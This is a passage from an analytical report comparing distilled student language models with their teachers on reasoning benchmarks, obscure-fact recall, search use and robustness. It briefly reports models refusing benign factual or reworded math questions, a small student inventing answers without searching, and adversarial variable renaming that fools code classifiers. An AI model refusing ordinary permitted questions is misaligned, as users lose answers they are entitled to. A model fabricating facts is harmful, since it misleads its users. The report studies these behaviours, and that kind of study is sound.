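*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) independently tested R1 and several of its students on AIME 2024 and found similar ratios. The 70-billion-parameter student kept 89% of R1's score, the 32-billion one 88% and the 8-billion one 58%. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, the two larger students scored 79.8% and 82.3%, above R1's 76.4%. Zhang and colleagues ran R1 only once and the students three times, so R1's scores are less certain.

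Retention also depends on how many attempts each model gets. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, higher than R1 scored on a single attempt. Voting raised R1's score only to 86.7%, so the student's retention rose from 70% to 96%. Voting improves a small model's results with little compute, but it needs short answers that a program can compare, so it would not work directly on a research plan or a long debugging session.

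### Small models trained by reinforcement learning alone

To test whether a small model could reach similar scores without a teacher, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. Over the four tests in the table above, the distilled model averaged 71.55% and the RL-only model 58.45%. DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation.

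Mistral got a different result five months later. *Magistral* (2025) compares three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, Magistral Medium. The second was trained with RL alone, and the third was trained on the solutions and then with RL.

| Test | Teacher | Distilled | RL only | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
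| AIME 2024 | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9% | 55.6% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| GPQA | 70.8% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.4% | 52.2% | 46.4% | 55.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 50.3% | 44.6% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 9.0% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The distilled model averaged 60.71% across the nine results Mistral reported for each version, and the RL-only model averaged 58.91%. Two of the nine are majority-vote scores on AIME problems that other results already cover. Without those two, the averages are nearly equal, at 54.2% and 53.8%.

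DeepSeek and Mistral disagree mainly because their RL-only models scored so differently. On AIME 2024, their distilled models were 7 points apart, while their RL-only models were 19 points apart. Mistral started from a different model and filtered 699,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that RL with a newer method beat distillation on Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek had used. DeepSeek's 13-point advantage for distillation therefore partly reflects how well its RL worked at the time.

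If a small model can reach nearly the same score by practicing on checkable problems, a high retention ratio is weak evidence that the teacher passed on anything the student could not have learned alone.

Combining distillation with RL worked best. The distilled model kept between 86% and 90% of the teacher's score on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and RL raised this to between 94% and 97%. The final model beat its teacher on MATH-500. The final model's retention therefore reflects both distillation and RL. Retention was lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering dozens of subjects, where the distilled model kept only 59% and the final model 71%. The distilled model's log-odds gap there was 0.57, against 0.19 to 0.39 on the other tests, so its weakness on this exam was somewhat greater than difficulty alone would explain.

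### Qwen3's smaller models

Alibaba distilled most of its Qwen3 models instead of putting each one through the four training stages it used for the flagship models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the five smallest dense models and one small mixture-of-experts model first trained on the teacher model's written answers and then went through on-policy distillation. This took one-tenth of the GPU hours that the four-stage process required.

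| Model, with reasoning on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 85.7% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4% (94%) | 70.9% (87%) | 98.0% (100%) | 65.8% (93%) | 62.6% (89%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% (93%) | 70.4% (86%) | 96.8% (99%) | 64.0% (90%) | 63.5% (90%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% (89%) | 67.3% (83%) | 97.4% (99%) | 62.0% (87%) | 57.5% (81%) |
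| Qwen3-4B | 73.8% (86%) | 65.6% (80%) | 97.0% (99%) | 55.9% (79%) | 54.2% (77%) |

These ratios are relative to the largest model, but Alibaba used either that model or Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The 4-billion-parameter model kept 90% of Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025, compared with 80% of the largest model's.

Qwen3-4B scores far higher than DeepSeek's students of similar size. On AIME 2025 it also beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, by 65.6% to 49.6%. Better distillation may be part of the reason, but the Qwen3 students also started from stronger base models.

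All these ratios come from the first half of 2025, so they are a poor guide to how close a 2026 student comes to a 2026 teacher. Small models kept improving quickly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes a newer family that again relied on distillation for its small models. Without a separate reasoning phase, the family's 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3-8B. Frontier models also improved over this period, so a student's higher score doesn't mean it caught up with its teacher.

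### Training data that resembles the tests

DeepSeek's student models trained mostly on the kinds of problems that the headline benchmarks contain. Mathematics and code made up 75% of their training examples and, because those solutions are long, about 92% of the tokens. Nearly all the examples were single exchanges.

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. Its experiment trained Qwen2.5 students on reasoning from a Qwen3-235B-A22B teacher, using either 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 mathematics prompts. The table shows average accuracy on open-ended tests, where the student writes an answer instead of picking one.

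| Student | Mathematics tests: general prompts | Mathematics tests: math prompts | General tests: general prompts | General tests: math prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.7% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 38.3% |
| 7B | 66.3% | 73.6% | 70.4% | 60.4% |
| 14B | 74.7% | 81.3% | 74.2% | 69.2% |
| Teacher | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Compared with general prompts, mathematics prompts raised the 7-billion-parameter student's retention on mathematics tests from 72% to 80% but lowered it on general tests from 83% to 72%. The mathematics set was less than a quarter the size of the general set, which makes the gain on mathematics more impressive but the loss on general tests harder to interpret.

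Boizard and colleagues attribute the loss on general tests to the reasoning format, which small students seem to handle badly outside the subject they practiced. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter student on the same mathematics prompts but with short answers, it scored 66.5% on the general tests, 6 points more than with long reasoning, so the prompts alone do not explain the loss.

A student can also keep most of its teacher's score on a benchmark that resembles few of its distillation examples. Science questions made up only 1.3% of DeepSeek's examples, yet the larger students kept about 90% of R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. They may have learned the necessary science in their original training, and general practice at reasoning may have helped them use it. Mistral saw a similar carryover when RL on mathematics alone raised a 24-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench,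 a coding test, from 22.7% to 38.3%.

### Answers that a program can check

When each question has a known answer, developers can remove wrong solutions from the training data. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to every reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It did not measure how much this helped the students, but R1's results on AIME 2024 suggest how much filtering could improve the data. R1 was right on 79.8% of single attempts and solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. On training problems of similar difficulty, about a fifth of unfiltered solutions would be wrong. With repeated sampling and a filter, the student could see correct solutions to nine in ten problems and almost no wrong answers.

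The need for answers that a program can check also limits what student models are trained on. Mistral removed proofs and multi-part problems from its training data because they are hard to check this way. Standard tests tend to use short, checkable answers for the same reason, so the training data and the tests leave out many of the same tasks.

Closed-ended tests may reveal little about what a student learned from its teacher, even when the choice of teacher matters a good deal. *MedPsy* (2026) compares three 4-billion-parameter students trained on the same 170,000 prompts, with answers from one teacher, from another, or from a mixture. Their averages on closed-ended medical tests differed by at most 0.41 points, but their scores on HealthBench, where other models grade free-form answers to health questions, differed by up to 11 points.

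### Tests near their ceiling

A model can have high retention on an easy test without being distilled. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier stage of R1 of the same size, by RL alone. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, R1-Zero scored 98% and R1 100%. On medium problems the scores were 59% and 83%, and on hard ones 17% and 34%. R1-Zero's retention ratio would therefore be 98%, 70% or 50%, depending on the difficulty of the problems.

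By the time of Qwen3, MATH-500 was hardly useful for distinguishing the models, since the 4-billion-parameter student scored one point below a teacher with almost 60 times as many parameters.

Multiple-choice tests similarly hide differences. With general prompts, Boizard and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student model kept 96% of its teacher's score on multiple-choice mathematics and 81% on open-ended mathematics. Guessing and easier questions could both contribute to this gap.

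### Leaked and familiar questions

Test questions can also end up in a model's training text, which lets the model score well without being able to solve similar new problems. DeepSeek tried to remove test questions from its data but acknowledges that variations of them or discussions of related problems may have remained.

AIME provides a rough check because it has new problems every year. The 2025 competition took place after DeepSeek had released its students, so they can't have trained on its problems. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" lists scores for R1 and three of its students on the 2024 and 2025 problems. R1's score fell from 79.8% to 70.0%, and the students' scores fell further.

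| DeepSeek student | Retention, AIME 2024 | Retention, AIME 2025 | Log-odds gap, 2024 | Log-odds gap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 87% | 64% | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Qwen, 32B | 91% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 70B | 88% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Harder problems alone should leave the log-odds gap roughly unchanged, but the gap about doubled for the two Qwen students and hardly changed for the Llama one. If the gap had stayed the same, the 32-billion-parameter student would have scored about 61% in 2025 instead of 49.6%, a difference of three or four problems out of 30.

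Qwen's models would show this pattern if the 2024 problems had leaked into their original training text. They would also show it if the 2025 problems happened to suit them badly, which is quite possible with only 30 problems a year. Mistral's distilled student had a gap of 0.39 in both years, but Mistral released it after the 2025 competition, so both sets of problems could have leaked. A larger set of new or rewritten problems would be a better test.

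Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking its questions into the training data, by using test scores to make decisions. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set while working out how to train R1. Mistral saved several versions of its distilled student and continued with the one that scored best on AIME 2024. That student kept 89% of its teacher's score on the 2024 problems and 86% on the 2025 problems, so selecting it this way probably added a few points at most.

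## Rare factual knowledge

Small students are likely to fall behind their teachers on rare facts, which can't be worked out by reasoning. A student can often reason its way to an answer on a headline benchmark, but it must either have the founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) stored in its parameters or look it up.

### Why facts need storage

A model that has learned long division can divide numbers it has never seen, and better training may fit the same skill into fewer parameters. Unrelated facts, however, have no common rule for a model to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example. If a model can tell from context that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years remain possible. Specifying the right one takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), regardless of the training method.

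Li relies on two earlier estimates of how much information one parameter can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and estimated about 2 bits. John Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. Multiplying either estimate by a model's number of parameters gives a ceiling on how much the model can hold.

| Parameters | Ceiling at 2 bits each | Ceiling at 3.6 bits each |
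|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) | 29 billion bits |
| 70 billion | 140 billion bits (17.5 gigabytes) | 252 billion bits |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.34 trillion bits (168 gigabytes) | 2.42 trillion bits |

At either rate, an 8-billion-parameter student has room for 1.2% of what R1 could hold.

Real models store less than this because the 2-bit figure assumes ideal training. Models usually need repetition to memorize a fact, and a rare fact may appear on only a few web pages. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The same parameters also have to hold vocabulary, grammar and reasoning skills, and later fine-tuning can erase some facts.

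Models tend to learn frequently mentioned facts first. A smaller model can therefore still name the capital of Norway, and the facts it lacks are mostly obscure.

### A test of obscure facts

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the first tier to the founding year of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth and the country that contains Tadekho Hill in the seventh. Li used six models of increasing capability to set the boundaries between tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if Qwen3-32B answered it correctly and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six models missed. Wrong answers and refusals score zero, and a model's overall score is its average over the tiers.

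Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models of known size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91) among models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. That percentage is somewhat inflated because Li left out models that refused unusually often or that later training had damaged.

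Factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models depends more on total parameters than on active parameters, the ones used for each token. Among 41 of these models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, yet it scores 44.8%, close to the 46.6% of Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion parameters in total, scores 31.8%. A model can therefore need little computation per token and still store a lot of factual knowledge, provided there is enough memory to hold all of its parameters.

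The study is a single-author preprint, and Li states that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the original April 2026 version for *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a LessWrong forum post. They found that the code didn't score answers the way the paper described, and they flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Size and score were still correlated, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the choices made.

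Li has since removed 89 questions and simplified the scoring. A score still determines a model's size only to within a factor of about three in either direction. This imprecision matters less for distillation, since the sizes of R1 and its students are public.

Refusals are a bigger problem for comparing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The newer model may well know as much as the older one, but it gets no credit for questions it refuses to answer.

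### Distilled models and smaller family members

Li's results include R1 and two of its students. All of them answered at least 95% of the questions in the first two tiers, so the table starts with the third.

| Model | Overall | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 70.3% | 96% | 87% | 68% | 25% |
| Llama student, 70B | 57.2% | 85% | 66% | 36% | 14% |
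| Llama-3.3-70B (not an R1 student) | 56.8% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 43.5% | 70% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

In the fifth tier, the Llama student keeps 53% of its teacher's score and the Qwen student keeps 12%, although both kept about 90% on AIME 2024. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain this, because the log-odds gap between student and teacher is also larger in the fifth tier than on AIME. The gap is 1.3 compared with 0.5 for the Llama student, and 3.2 compared with 0.4 for the Qwen student.

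The Qwen student's gap is probably overstated. Li put questions in the fourth tier only if Qwen3-32B had missed them, and in the fifth only if Qwen3-235B-A22B had, so a related Qwen model is likely to miss many of the same questions. This affects the Llama student less, and its gap still more than doubles.

Distillation itself probably didn't remove the facts. Li's line predicts 69% for a model of R1's size, 53% for one with 70 billion parameters and 48% for one with 32 billion, and all three models score within 5 points of the prediction. The Llama student also scores almost the same as Llama-3.3-70B, so training on R1's answers seems to have neither added nor removed much factual knowledge, as one would expect when three-quarters of the examples were mathematics and code.

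The Qwen student was slightly ahead on AIME 2024 but is 14 points behind on obscure facts, so a single general ability could not produce both results. Based on Li's line, size accounts for about 5 points of the difference. Most of the rest may come from the students' starting models, since Qwen2.5-72B scores 7 points below Llama-3.3-70B at almost the same size.

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the distilled Qwen3-8B scores 42.2% overall, or 77% of the largest model's 54.7%. But the family is a less reliable comparison because Li used two of its models to set the tiers, so its tier-by-tier gaps partly reflect how Li chose the questions.

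In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, scores drop most steeply between the mini and nano versions. The flagship scores 72.3%, the mini version 64.4% and the nano version 40.0%. In the fifth tier, their scores are 72%, 53% and 6%. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models. Refusals may account for some of the drop, because Li found that the small models of the earlier GPT-5 generation often declined to answer.

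DeepSeek's V4 models are an exception. V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scores 74.8%, while V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scores 60.1%. V4 Pro's score rises to 77.3% with reasoning turned on, so comparing two models from the same family in only one mode can be misleading.

A teacher's text can pass on facts, including false ones. When models from different companies both get an obscure question wrong, they hardly ever give the same wrong answer. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Mistral or Qwen-Max on 36% to 50% of the questions that both models missed. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 on text from several other models, though the evidence is only suggestive because the number of shared errors is small.

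### The Densing Law

The benchmark scores of small models have risen quickly without the models getting bigger. Xiao and colleagues described this trend in 2024 as the Densing Law. They define a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, and its capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Li takes the law to mean that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model could match a model from a year earlier that is almost 11 times its size.

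To check whether the Densing Law holds for facts, Li fitted scores on the test to model size and release date, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it held, models of a given size would gain about 1.3 points a month. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so Li could not distinguish it from zero.

Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn the original version of this result by adjusting for vendor and model family, removing the open models that had set the tiers, and changing the scoring, but the trend stayed close to zero. They object to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because the law was never meant to cover recall of facts. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding about facts.

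Slow progress is still possible. The upper end of the interval, 0.33 points a month, is about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. That would be useful, but far less than the law describes.

At a fixed model size, scores rose by 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and by 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, they rose by 0.03 points a month, though Li had results for only 10 models.

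If these trends continue, a small student could soon match R1 on GPQA while knowing about as many obscure facts as small models do now. Longer reasoning would help only a little. Across 30 models that Li tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning added an average of 2.3 points but gave no benefit in the most obscure tier.

### Compressed models that keep their knowledge scores

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original and found that knowledge survived much better than reasoning. The distilled students were two Minitron models with half the original's parameters. Nvidia made one by removing whole layers and the other by narrowing the layers. The table shows the average share of the original's score that each version kept.

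| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, layers removed | 92% | 47% | 49% |
| Minitron, layers narrowed | 95% | 61% | 45% |
| Half the weights removed by Wanda, no distillation | 84% | 40% | 73% |
| Half the weights removed by SparseGPT, no distillation | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits (AWQ) | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The knowledge tests are multiple-choice and include MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a text. Most of the questions concern widely taught material, and a model can often recognize a right answer that it could not have produced on its own. Li's results suggest that small models keep such widely taught knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B answered 95% of the first-tier questions and 88% of the second-tier questions, close to Llama-3.1-8B's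 97% and 96%.

The Minitron students are also much closer in size to their teacher than R1's students are. R1 has almost 10 times as many parameters as its largest student. On Li's line, halving a model's size lowers its score by only about 5 points. Llama-3.1-8B scores 39.2% on Li's test, so an ordinary model half its size should score about 34%, or 88% of the larger model's score. So a model could be halved and keep most of its score, even on rare facts, without contradicting Li's results.

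The student with fewer layers scored 60.9% on MMLU, close to the original's 61.4%, and guessing explains little of that retention. Guessing inflates the students' reasoning scores more. On GPQA Diamond, one of the three reasoning tests, the student with narrowed layers scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give, but this is 76% of the original's 33.3%. Without GPQA, the students kept 29% and 54% of the original's reasoning score.

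Pruning is the best explanation for that loss. Wanda and SparseGPT removed weights without distillation and produced the same pattern, so distillation can't be its general cause. How a model is pruned also matters. Both Minitron students were distilled the same way, but on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the one with fewer layers scored 30.0% and the one with narrower layers scored 51.6%.

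The damage also varies from model to model. After Wanda removed half of their weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 25% of its GSM8K score, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 87%. Pruning methods use sample texts, called calibration data, to decide which weights matter. Von Rad and colleagues raised the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% with calibration data suited to reasoning, so part of the loss comes from the choice of texts. DeepSeek trained R1's students on worked solutions and didn't prune them, and they kept most of their teacher's reasoning scores.

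A lack of instruction tuning could also lower scores on written tests, because an untuned model may ramble or put its answer in the wrong form. Von Rad and colleagues generally used instruction-tuned models, but the two Minitron students' poor instruction-following scores leave some doubt about whether they were tuned. The GSM8K and MATH-500 prompts included four worked examples, which should have helped with the form. The SparseGPT model also kept 88% of its instruction-following score but lost more than half of its reasoning score. Missing instruction tuning may have worsened the Minitron results, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

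### Answering from memory

Zhang and colleagues tested factual recall and reasoning in R1 and the models distilled from it. To test recall, they had the models answer questions from MuSiQue from memory. Each question requires several facts, such as who a person is and where that person was born. The table shows the models' exact-match scores on MuSiQue and their average score on three reasoning tests, which cover mathematics, logic and the order of events.

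| Model | Reasoning average | MuSiQue, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1% | 17.0% |
| R1 stored at 2.51 bits per parameter | 84.8% | 17.0% |
| R1 stored at 1.58 bits per parameter | 78.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama student, 70B | 81.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 82.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama student, 8B | 65.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen student matches its teacher on reasoning but keeps only 16% of the teacher's MuSiQue score. It again scores slightly higher than the Llama student on reasoning but much lower on facts, this time on questions that Li did not help choose.

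Questions that combine facts exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Suppose every question needed two independent facts. R1's score of 17% would then mean that it knew about 41% of the facts, since 0.41 × 0.41 is about 0.17. The Qwen student kept only 16% of R1's score, but it would know about 40% as many facts as R1, or 16% of the total. Research questions often combine facts, so the drop in score may be more relevant in practice than the drop in facts known.

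The Llama student's deficit is less certain. R1's exact-match scores are all whole percentages, which suggests the test had about 100 questions. With so few, chance could easily account for the difference between 17.0% and 13.3%, but not for a drop to 2.7%.

The compressed versions of R1 have as many parameters as the original but store each one less precisely. At a nominal 1.58 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.06 trillion bits, below the ceiling of 1.34 trillion calculated above. It still keeps 82% of the original's MuSiQue score, which fits the view that R1 had stored far less than the ceiling. Smaller models seem to have less unused capacity. When Zhang and colleagues used GPTQ to store the Llama student's parameters in 3 bits each, its score fell from 13.3% to 4.7%.

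### What search restores

A student model with a search tool can look up facts it doesn't remember, but only if it uses the tool. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search, Do not Guess*, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. The teacher answered 18,000 training questions from HotpotQA, which require several facts each, and could search at any point. The researchers then trained the student on the teacher's trajectories that ended in a correct or nearly correct answer.

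On 500 new questions, the student scored 47.9% and the teacher 60.3%, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. The student also searched less, averaging 1.89 searches per question compared with the teacher's 3.02.

The training data helps explain why. The teacher sometimes skipped a search because it had memorized the fact, and the student learned from its trajectories to skip the search too. But the student hadn't memorized the fact, so it made up an answer. When Liu and colleagues had people examine the failures, the main causes were too few searches and invented answers.

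In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence that the teacher had found. The model scored 74.7%. They compare this with the student's 47.9% and conclude that finding information is the main bottleneck. The comparison overstates how much finding information matters, because the 926 questions exclude everything the teacher got wrong. The model also failed on about a quarter of the questions even with the evidence, so it had trouble reading and combining the facts too.

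Their remedy, the Always-Search Policy, was to keep only trajectories in which the teacher consistently searched for its information and to discard those in which it relied on phrases such as "I remember". The student trained on this set made 2.47 searches per question.

| Test, with search | Teacher, 32B | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, always searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3% | 47.9% | 57.6% |
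| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 69.9% | 44.1% | 58.5% |
| Bamboogle | 73.1% | 53.2% | 70.6% |
| MuSiQue | 32.5% | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| Frames | 36.6% | 16.7% | 25.2% |
| LongSeAL | 13.5% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 21.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

On HotpotQA, retention rose from 79% to 96%. On MuSiQue, the student scored 29.2%, slightly above the 27.5% that R1 scored from memory in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partial credit for overlapping words. The two studies may have used different questions and slightly different scoring, but with search, a 1.7-billion-parameter model seems to have roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter model working from memory.

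Liu and colleagues also tested whether the student could save time by searching only when it was unsure. They had models answer from memory the 10% of search queries they were most confident about. This lowered the teacher's score by 0.6 points and the student's by 15. The student's score fell so far because each question involves several queries, and one wrong answer can lead to errors in the rest. A small student is therefore better off looking up even the facts it seems to know, which adds back some of the running cost that distillation was supposed to save.

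### Facts a researcher needs before searching

Many facts that matter in machine-learning research are easy to look up because the researcher already knows what to search for. They include a library's default learning rate, the arguments a function accepts, the number of examples in a dataset, and the score a named method reached in a paper. A small student model that reliably searches should lose little by not remembering them.

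Other facts are useful because they prompt a student to look up details it would otherwise not search for. A sudden jump in the training loss may come from numbers too large for the chosen precision, but a student that hasn't learned this connection may adjust the learning rate instead. A surprisingly good result should make a researcher check whether test examples have leaked into the training data. Someone with a new idea needs to suspect that it already exists under another name, and it helps to know the name.

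The search results give some support to this distinction. Always searching helped most on tests such as Bamboogle and made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus, where much of the task is working out what to search for. BrowseComp-Plus is also harder, so the student may have failed for other reasons.

Small models may retain facts about machine learning more easily than equally specialized facts from other fields. Li found that a model's knowledge of a researcher depends heavily on how often web pages mention their work, and that widely used tools with distinctive names help a lot. Li left machine-learning researchers out of the main test because their work appears so often in training text. In a separate check of 20 researchers, models recognized every machine-learning researcher at least 43% of the time, including some with fewer than 300 citations. This check was very small, and recognizing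 a name is much easier than knowing why a training run failed.

Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge in the student's instructions, for example as a list of common faults to check after every experiment. This works for faults that someone has thought to write down.

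## Performance on unfamiliar problems

A list of known faults doesn't help with a fault that nobody has written down, and research produces many of those. How well a student copes with out-of-distribution problems depends on what is unfamiliar about them. It could be:

- the wording, when a familiar problem appears in other words or another format
- the problem itself, when the student has practiced the type but never seen this example
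- the subject, when the distillation data left it out
- the kind of task, as when a student that has practiced writing solutions has to check one.

### Familiar problems in different words

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does, so it should not change a model's prediction about it. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, tested this on clone detection (whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and vulnerability prediction (whether a function contains a security flaw). The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and the students were distilled with two methods, AVATAR and MORPH. On ordinary code, most students scored within 3 points of their teachers.

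Three automated attacks then searched for new names that would make a model change a correct answer. The table shows how often one of these attacks, ALERT, succeeded.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 16.9% | 48.6% | 33.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 15.6% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability prediction | 59.3% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
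| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability prediction | 79.6% | 79.5% | 86.1% |

Across all three attacks, the student was easier to fool than its teacher in 20 of 24 comparisons. Awal and colleagues' headline figure, a performance drop "up to 285% greater" in students, seems to come from the first row, where the difference is largest. But 48.6% is 2.9 times 16.9%, or about 190% greater.

General weakness doesn't fully explain that first row. The AVATAR student trails CodeBERT by 0.8 in log-odds on unchanged code and by about 1.5 after the attack, counting both the original errors and the overturned answers. But the attacks measure the worst case, because ALERT tries up to 30 replacements for each name to find one that overturns the answer. An ordinary programmer's choice of names would do less harm.

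The study's other well-known figure, behavioral discrepancies of up to 62%, comes from MetaCompress, a set of four checks that compare teacher and student on the same unaltered inputs. Wang presents both figures as evidence about altered programs, which is wrong for the 62%. One check takes the inputs on which the teacher is at least 90% confident and tests whether the student gives the same answer with at least 90% confidence. In vulnerability prediction, the AVATAR student of GraphCodeBERT failed this check on 62% of such inputs. In clone detection, the students failed it on only 3% to 4%.

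The large discrepancies occurred on a task that the teachers could barely do, with about 61% accuracy on a question with two possible answers. The students disagreed with their teacher on 29% to 36% of inputs, whereas two unrelated models with 61% accuracy would disagree on about 48%. The students had therefore learned part of their teachers' behavior, including many of their mistakes.

These models are also old and tiny. CodeBERT dates from 2020 and has 125 million parameters, and one of the study's distillation methods shrinks it from 476 megabytes to 3. The models only classify code, so the results are weak evidence about a student with billions of parameters that writes programs.

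Training can reduce the damage. *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025) reports that earlier compressed models were four times less robust than the originals to changes such as replacing a parameter's name with a synonym. The paper's method, MORPH, therefore includes altered programs in the distillation data. In Awal and colleagues' tests, MORPH's students resisted attack better than AVATAR's in 8 of 12 comparisons, but were usually still easier to fool than their teachers.

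*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on AIME problems whose text had been altered in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes reverse every word or write the problem along a zigzag in a grid, while others insert double negatives or interleave the problem with a second one. The prompt always explains how to recover the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. The five open models, including a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the changes, and up to 100% on some of them.

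Distillation may have little to do with this. Golikov and colleagues didn't test R1 itself, and their open group included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has not said was distilled from any of the frontier models in the comparison. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, which penalizes models that use many tokens to decode the text. In a second experiment, they kept the original wording but put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of problems grew.

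Chance can make rewording look more harmful than it is. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automated search for rewritten problems that a model gets wrong, and R1's 8-billion-parameter student was one of the models tested. When retested on rewritten problems it had already failed, this student averaged 54.4% correct on those based on GSM8K and 46.5% on those based on MATH-500, so about half of the failures didn't recur.

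### New problems of a familiar type

R1's larger students do about as well on new competition problems as their scores on older ones would predict. The best evidence comes from MathArena, a project that runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) lists MathArena's results for R1 and three of its students on four competitions from the first five months of 2025: AIME, HMMT (organized by Harvard and MIT), BRUMO (Brown) and SMT (Stanford). DeepSeek had released all four models before these competitions took place.

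| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT | BRUMO | SMT | Average |
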